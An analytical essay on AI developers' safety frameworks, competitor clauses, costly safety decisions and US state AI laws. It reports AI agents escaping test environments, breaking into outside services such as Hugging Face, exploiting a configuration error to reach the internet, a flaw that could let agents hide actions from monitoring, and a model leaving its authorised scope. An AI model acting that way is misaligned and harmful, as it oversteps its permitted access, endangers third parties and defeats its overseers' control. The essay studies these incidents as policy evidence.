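Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a model show that neither theft nor misuse of it, even by a leading state, would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of its AI development, test its models and publish the results. It does not promise to meet the recommended standard unless its competitors do.

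Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. It still promises to delay development and release in two situations.

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has "a significant lead".
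- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers the case where a close rival has weak safeguards, although competition puts the most pressure on safety in that case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison of its risks with theirs and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This approval requirement is a real check, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide alone.

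The promises also depend on Anthropic's own definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and that other factors might keep offsetting AI's contribution. This reasoning is defensible, but it means AI could be doing much of the research before either promise to delay applied.

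### The reasons Anthropic's leaders gave

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a much longer defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he stressed that the views were his own. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

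Karnofsky argues that there is a wide "grey zone" between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of helping weapon-makers was low. Nine months later, despite much effort, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this zone would fall behind its competitors, and he expects governments and competitors would dismiss its warning as a false alarm.

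Karnofsky also says that the old promise affected the people assessing risk. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause that could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

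This is a rare insider's account of a conflict of interest in a safety decision. Version 3.0 eases the pressure by removing the automatic pause that an honest answer could trigger. Anthropic could instead have kept that rule and given the assessment to people with no stake in the result. Karnofsky would presumably object that an outsider's verdict would force the same unhelpful pause. But his arguments about biased assessment and futile pauses are separate, and only the one about pauses is a reason to drop the promise rather than change who applies it.

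Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable. It got teams across the company to cooperate on filters that stop users from extracting weapons advice, and he believes the filters would have been weaker without it. Staff also hesitated to relax a safeguard when they would have to explain the change in a public report. But the policy also set security goals for later models, which Anthropic's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of reaching within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect those models from state-backed thieves by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree.

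Critics objected more to what Anthropic had led them to believe than to the reasoning. In a LessWrong forum discussion of Karnofsky's essay, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change that commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that his earlier writing had always allowed for escape clauses, and he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was unconditional.

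METR's 2023 escape clause was more demanding than the one Anthropic adopted. A developer could continue only after exhausting other ways to reduce the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and it had to tell its staff, board and government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic kept part of this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Karnofsky doubts that a dramatic announcement would have made anyone act.

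Another commenter was astonished that so few people mentioned the money that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to make from Anthropic's share listing. That interest is a reason to check Karnofsky's arguments against evidence from people without shares, though it does not make his arguments wrong. The check is particularly important for his prediction that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

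### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI had already adopted a competitor clause in April 2025. OpenAI may lower its requirements for a type of danger if another developer releases a model that has High or Critical capability in that area but lacks comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously" confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

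As written, OpenAI's policy is stricter than Anthropic's because it reverses the burden of proof. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can show that a rival has weaker ones. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful, so it does not have to delay when the evidence is unclear.

However, OpenAI's conditions are easier to avoid than they look. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A rival's carelessness can therefore affect a routine decision without OpenAI formally invoking the clause or announcing anything.

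In the framework, OpenAI also promised unconditionally to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the document, much of which dated from 2023, and had paused some training in the meantime, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and described the stronger safeguards it required for release.

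OpenAI can therefore argue that it kept the promise, since it specified safeguards before release. But it designated its first Critical model two weeks after disclosing that the rewrite was unfinished, so it was deciding what the highest level required when it already had a finished product to release. Who was applying the rules is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

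Some jurisdictions now require safety frameworks, so since May 2026 OpenAI has had a separate document for its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both those duties and its practices that go beyond the law. The promises that only OpenAI can enforce therefore remain in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can rewrite.

Other developers have also tied their rules to what competitors do. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model could fall below the threshold because a rival's product already offered the same help. One test in xAI's August 2025 framework instead required the model to answer fewer than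 1 in 20 forbidden requests, a limit that xAI can change but that does not depend on what rivals do.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gives a quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

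They also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting and measuring acceptable risk | 17% | 39% |

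The gap is widest in governance, even though companies could appoint a risk officer or involve internal auditors now, without any scientific breakthrough. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In other dangerous industries, these roles help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards weaken across the industry. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to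 tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat.

The scores measure how much a company has promised in writing, not how safely it behaves. The researchers acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective and that they assessed whether commitments exist rather than how good they are. They did the study at SaferAI and based their criteria on a risk management scheme that some of them had helped design. Someone who agrees with Karnofsky would reject the study's premise that more binding promises are better. The study predates version 3.0, so Anthropic scored 34 per cent while it still had the old pause commitment.

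Even so, the study is good evidence that outsiders cannot tell from most frameworks what a company will do or whether it has kept its commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on whether frameworks reduce risk, and much of what Karnofsky reports about their benefits comes from inside one company.

### When every promise depends on a rival

The best argument for a competitor clause is that stopping alone may achieve little. Anthropic warns that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research. The race example in the previous section offers some support, since a firm that slowed down alone lost much of its expected payoff and barely reduced the risk. A conditional promise is also more honest than an unconditional one that the company would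 drop under pressure.

But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. Suppose two firms' safeguards both rate 10 out of 10, and each firm may drop to one point above its rival. If firm B releases a model with safeguards at 4, firm A may drop to 5. A is still the safer firm and has kept its word, but the public has lost half of A's protection because of B's decision.

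The standard can fall even if neither firm is careless. Companies keep many of their safeguards secret, so each firm might underestimate its rival's by, say, two points.

| Step | Firm that moves | Its estimate of its rival | Its new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | A | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | B | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | A | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | B | 3 | 4 |

After six steps the firms are where B's careless release would have put them, and each believes that it is the safer one. With accurate information, neither would have moved. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation therefore matters a great deal, but OpenAI itself decides when the requirement has been met. Its condition about overall risk is weaker protection, because each drop of a point or two looks small beside the risk that the rival already seems to pose. An outside body that inspected both firms could prevent these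 drops, as could a minimum level that applied to each firm whatever the other did.

Anthropic's clause works differently because it depends on time. Suppose A is six months ahead of B, needs nine months to complete its safety case, and no longer considers its lead significant once it falls below two months. B has the same policy but weak safeguards, and does not slow down. A waits four months, then carries on with five months of safety work unfinished. B never has to wait, because it is never ahead and A has no completed safety case for it to match. If A needed only three months, it would finish in time, and B would have to match A's protections before going further. The clause can raise standards, but only if the leader can finish its safety work before its lead stops being significant.

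Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI companies do more than respond to the race. He told Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, that they had stalled regulation for years and that turning their voluntary commitments into law might have prevented the race from escalating. His criticism suggests judging a company with a competitor clause partly by how hard it tries to get its rivals bound by the same rule, though it does not show that a pause by one company would work.

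### Power, victory or concern

Anthropic's revisions fit the claim that companies keep safety measures as long as doing so requires little sacrifice. The company kept its promise to pause while the highest thresholds were distant, and dropped it when its leaders thought they might soon reach them. The roadmaps and risk reports that replaced the promise take staff time but do not delay a model. Karnofsky denies that an approaching danger prompted the change and says he was correcting design flaws, although he also called the change urgent, partly because the last possible moment to make it "could be relatively soon". He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". That is a sensible aim for a reformer inside a company, but it is also what a power-seeking company would want from its safety staff.

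Under the lead clause, Anthropic promises to wait only while it is far ahead, and it can proceed when a rival catches up. This fits a victory-seeking firm better than a power-seeking one, which would make the promise only for the goodwill. The promise has restricted Anthropic little so far, because it applies only to models more capable than any the company has acknowledged having.

Some details of Anthropic's approach fit concern for the public better than commercial self-interest. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, including its own, and that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary costs. A firm trying to raise its rivals' costs would be unlikely to recommend sparing smaller developers, although they are not Anthropic's main rivals. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside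 reviewers and to demand a review, which slightly reduced the executives' control.

OpenAI's clause also seems to reflect worry about a race to the bottom, since it sets a burden of proof and requires OpenAI to stay safer than the rival. But OpenAI wrote it when it had no model at the Critical level and the conditions did not restrict it. The rewrite is a better test of OpenAI's motives, because the company now has such a model to sell and can estimate what each condition would cost.

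## Decisions that cost the companies something

A company gives up little by rewriting its safety framework until it has a model to hold back or a customer to turn away. Between 2023 and late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions that required sacrifices, or would have if the companies had kept their word. Anyone who claims that developers keep only easy safety measures has to explain these decisions.

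### Why a loss can reveal a motive

Any company can say that it puts safety first, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the claim. Actions can be better evidence. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that employers may value a degree that teaches nothing useful for the job, because able people find studying easier and others are less likely to bother. An action reveals a hidden quality if it is a smaller sacrifice for those who have the quality than for those who lack it. When a company that cares about the public turns down a contract it thinks harmful, it loses money but gets something it wants, while a company that cares only about its own power would get nothing in return.

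Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be power-seeking, victory-seeking or sincerely concerned. All three kinds of developer would publish a warning about AI, so a warning leaves the chance of sincerity at one in three. Then the developer refuses a large contract, citing its principles. If a sincere developer would do that 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 15 per cent, the chance of sincerity rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.15), or 67 per cent. But if a power-seeking developer would refuse 40 per cent of the time, because refusing attracts other customers, the chance is only 52 per cent. These numbers are invented. A large loss is useful evidence of sincerity only if a selfish company would have been unlikely to accept it.

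A company's decision to accept a large loss is not always evidence of its motives. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled them for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The department later lifted the restrictions. Almost any company would have obeyed them, whatever its motives.

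A selfish company may also hold back because it fears lawsuits, wants to look careful before it sells shares, or has a product that does not work well enough. Or it may fear losing its researchers. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Executives who disagree with such people may still slow down to keep them, in which case the decision reflects the staff's sincere concern rather than the executives' own.

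### The computing power OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years, but the team did not get it. In May 2024 both the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because it covered only the computing capacity that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's total capacity later grew tenfold, the promised share would shrink to 2 per cent. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise by providing the capacity late, when it would have been a smaller share of the total.

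OpenAI broke the promise while its rivals were catching up, though no law or customer forced it to. Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. Computing power was scarce, and OpenAI could not use the team's chips to compete with them. The announcement had already brought OpenAI goodwill and probably some recruits. Outsiders had no timetable for checking whether OpenAI was keeping the promise, so it faced no consequences for breaking it until the team's members began to leave.

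This case is evidence against sincere concern, or at least against concern strong enough to decide who got the chips. An outsider would have to know whether the chips went to paying customers or to training stronger models to distinguish between the other two explanations.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had supported the US military since June 2024 and, by its own account, was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

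Anthropic knew before its final refusal that the Pentagon was threatening to label it a supply chain risk. In a statement at the time, it called such a step unprecedented for an American company and promised that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump told all federal agencies in February to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the label under two laws on 3 March.

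Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by retaliating against its public criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in the San Francisco case required a bad motive on the supplier's part, but the Washington majority held that the law before it did not. The dissenting judge thought both laws required one.

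The Washington majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused a task mid-operation. The evidence for that fear was thin in places. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

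On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

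The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. It kept using the model in the Iran war after talks with Anthropic collapsed, but by September it was about to move all its classified AI work elsewhere (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that the company was "definitely" still a risk. He also complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That refusal would be much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes.

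It is unclear how much money Anthropic lost by refusing. Mint reported that government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue, which would be under $330 million for the first nine months of 2026. That may understate the loss, because Anthropic gave the figure months after Trump's order and it leaves out contractors who dropped Claude. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it missed out on billions of dollars in business, but the company is suing over its designation and so has a reason to give a high estimate. In its share prospectus, where a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits from investors, Anthropic wrote only that it "may experience material revenue losses".

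Anthropic could also afford to refuse. According to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in February, the month of the break. Nine months later, investors valued it at about four times as much. The rise doesn't prove that refusing was profitable, because Anthropic's sales were growing fast anyway. Dubach thinks safety is now more of a handicap than an advantage for Anthropic, since it slows some products and limits how many customers the company can serve.

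Anthropic lost the government's business and remained at the frontier, so it has passed the sceptics' test, except that the size of the cost is disputed. The refusal does not prove that Anthropic is generally willing to make sacrifices, because the government was a small, though powerful, customer and Anthropic did not have to slow down its research.

The refusal also did little to restrict the military's use of AI. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that records the Intercept sued to obtain show that OpenAI, Google and xAI also work closely with the Pentagon. Unless those companies insist on the same limits as Anthropic, the Pentagon can get from one of them what Anthropic will not sell.

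### The pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a controlled environment during a test. They broke into five services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted the work piece by piece under new controls. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on practice tasks, for the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August according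 to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. It released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause.

OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another reason was that on 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its framework required safeguards during development at that level, so by pausing, OpenAI was partly keeping a promise that had become expensive. Keeping the promise is better evidence of concern than making it was. But OpenAI could also expect lawsuits if its agents escaped again through weaknesses it already knew about.

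The US government was not pressing for a pause. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not, Axios reported.

The 20 per cent overhead of the new monitoring happens to match what OpenAI promised the Superalignment team in 2023, but the purposes differ. The team was meant to study how to control systems that did not exist yet. The monitoring is for systems that had already attacked other companies, and OpenAI could hardly keep using them without it. A selfish company would therefore be much more likely to do the monitoring than the research.

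A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of agents try to break out of its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, then resumed reinforcement learning and its internal use of frontier models on 1 October.

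OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. The pause had lasted 11 days, but its announcements made it look like 33. On 22 October, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether 11 days was long enough.

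The pause was also useful publicity. OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors that month. When the Associated Press examined what AI companies stood to gain from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the company had just paused training. "People want to know AI is being developed safely," she said in the article, which the Los Angeles Times carried.

Anthropic disclosed its own delay more quietly, in the prospectus it published on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that the company had put off the main training of a new frontier model for more than a month because it wanted better protection against theft of the model and of its intellectual property. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests, after a testing partner mistakenly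 left an internet connection open.

A delay like this can cost more than losing the Pentagon's business. Anthropic took in about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. Assuming, for illustration, that the new model would have added 10 per cent to that, a month's delay would cost about $560 million, well above the most that government contracts could have brought in over nine months. Anthropic could easily bear the loss, with $131 billion on hand according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but the comparison supports the view that delay costs developers more than most other concessions.

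Anthropic revealed the delay only in a legal filing, so publicity is an unlikely motive. Commercial self-interest is a likely one, because a stolen model would help Anthropic's competitors as well as criminals and hostile states. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down for safety unless the whole industry does. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to spend money on safety. Anthropic had a reason to understate that willingness in the prospectus, because investors are the readers most likely to object to the spending. It also has a reason to stress its caution elsewhere.

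### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for public release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI gave up the sales a better model would have brought, though it could still sell GPT-6 Astra.

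The safety problem was also a defect in the product. A business that asks an agent to tidy one database does not want it to open three others, and the business may sue if it does. After the July break-in, another public failure would have been especially damaging. A company with no concern for the public might well have made the same decision. Withholding a model that obeyed paying customers perfectly but put other people at risk would have been stronger evidence of OpenAI's concern for the public.

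### How well each explanation fits

A power-seeking company loses customers and income when it withholds a model. A victory-seeking company loses much less, because it can still use the model for its own research. Pausing training and internal use hurts the victory-seeking company more, because progress towards the next model slows while sales of existing products continue.

| Decision | Power-seeking | Victory-seeking | Concern for the public |
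|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not deliver the promised computing power | Fits, though making such a large promise does not | Fits | Fits badly |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Fits only if it expected to gain more elsewhere | Fits, if it could stay in the race without the Pentagon | Fits |
| OpenAI's pause after the break-in | Fits, given the legal risk | Fits if the leak endangered its own research | Fits |
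| OpenAI's 11-day pause in September | Fits, given the legal risk and publicity | Fits badly, unless another escape would have cost more time | Fits |
| Anthropic delays training for more than a month | Fits, since it protects valuable property | Fits, since theft would help rivals | Fits |
| OpenAI does not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Fits if the defect would have driven customers away | Fits, if research use can continue | Fits |

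Only two of these decisions help much in judging the companies' motives. The broken promise is evidence against concern for the public as a motive, and the Pentagon dispute is evidence against a simple form of power-seeking, because Anthropic gave up both income and influence over its own government. The dispute is weaker evidence against victory-seeking, because Anthropic did not need the Pentagon's money. But Anthropic did risk its place in the race by provoking officials, since the export restrictions in June showed that the government could take its best models off the market.

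Five of the six decisions are consistent with concern for the public, but this is partly because of which decisions become known. A pause makes news, while a release that a more careful company would have delayed usually looks like any other launch. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the exception, and there may be many smaller decisions like it that outsiders haven't heard about.

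The claim that no developer gives up anything important for safety is therefore too strong if a powerful customer or a month of training counts as important. But neither company has knowingly given up its place at the frontier, and both made these decisions before they had public shareholders. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. Anthropic has been listed only since 19 November, so this has not yet been tested.

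## American state laws and the election money spent on them

Shareholders could press a developer to release a model that its safety staff want to hold back. A legislature could counter that pressure by setting a standard that the company cannot rewrite. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so California and New York wrote the first American laws for frontier developers. The companies lobbied over both laws, and some of their executives and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

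### California's first bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Any company doing business in California would have had to comply, wherever it was based.

A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that killed many people or did $500 million of damage. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

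In an early letter, Anthropic declined to support the bill as written, though it called the core aims worthy and proposed substantial changes. Wiener adopted many of them in August. He dropped the proposed state agency for frontier models and the penalty of perjury for false statements. He also cut most of the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred, as Anthropic had asked. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain.

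OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted federal policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Google and Meta also sent him letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, ThePrint reported.

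These letters fit poorly with the theory that big developers want regulation as a barrier to competitors. In May 2023 Altman had told a Senate hearing that he favoured licences for the most capable models. OpenAI nevertheless opposed SB 1047, whose requirements it could easily afford to meet and would have applied to every newcomer that reached the frontier. Three of the largest AI companies opposed the bill or complained about it, although critics said it would concentrate power in the largest companies. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, supported it.

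Kwon's objection to state laws was reasonable, since fifty different reporting rules could cost companies a great deal without making anyone safer. But no comparable federal law was close to passing, so defeating SB 1047 meant there would be no such rule for the time being. A company that objects only to duplication should accept the same duties in a federal law.

California's SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size, regardless of how people used them, and could create a false sense of security about smaller ones. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, another bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. His objection to size thresholds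 therefore cannot fully explain the veto. It is unknown how much the companies' letters influenced his decision. Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress and prominent AI researchers had also opposed the bill.

### What survived into law

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish reports on new models and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. The law omits SB 1047's yearly audits and shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already made similar commitments to federal or European authorities.

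New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in the same direction. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with a text modelled on California's. Legislators resisted, and in December they settled on a compromise that dropped the ban and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and secured a dedicated oversight office, which large developers will pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

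| Law | Main duty | Who has the heaviest duties | Companies' positions | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms; hire a yearly auditor | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Anthropic moved from no support to cautious approval; OpenAI opposed it; Google and Meta raised concerns | Lost a new state agency, the perjury penalty and most lawsuits before harm |
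| SB 53, California (2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count | Has no yearly audits or shutdown duty, unlike SB 1047 |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Publish a detailed framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The same as SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it | Lost the ban on unreasonably risky releases and nine-tenths of the maximum fines |

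Other states took up frontier AI bills in 2026, including Illinois with SB 315 and Utah with HB 286. The Utah bill had the same thresholds as California's law and required safety plans and incident reports. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Developers are not the only source of pressure on these bills. The Utah bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, still went on to defeat a sitting state senator with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote.

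California and New York dropped provisions that would have let the state, a court or an auditor judge whether a developer had been careful enough before anyone was harmed. The remaining provisions mostly require the developer to explain its own judgment. The think-tank executive in Wei and colleagues' study feared this outcome, in which private safety frameworks set the terms of public regulation.

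The fines are also small for the companies they cover. New York's maximum for a repeat violation equals about 35 minutes of Anthropic's average revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and even the original maximum of $30 million equals only about six hours. A fine of that size would hardly deter a company from releasing a model a month early, though bad publicity or a lawsuit from a victim might.

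Required disclosure still has some value, though it does not stop developers from changing their promises. New York gives developers 30 days to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks, so they cannot quietly weaken a promise. SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks, so it did not prevent Anthropic from replacing its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

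### Whom the size thresholds spare

Both laws exempt a start-up with $20 million in annual sales from their heaviest duties. This counts strongly against the claim that frontier developers backed the laws to keep small firms out of the market. The cost of reaching 10²⁶ calculations also counts strongly against it, and most start-ups never attempt to reach that level because they build their products on other companies' models.

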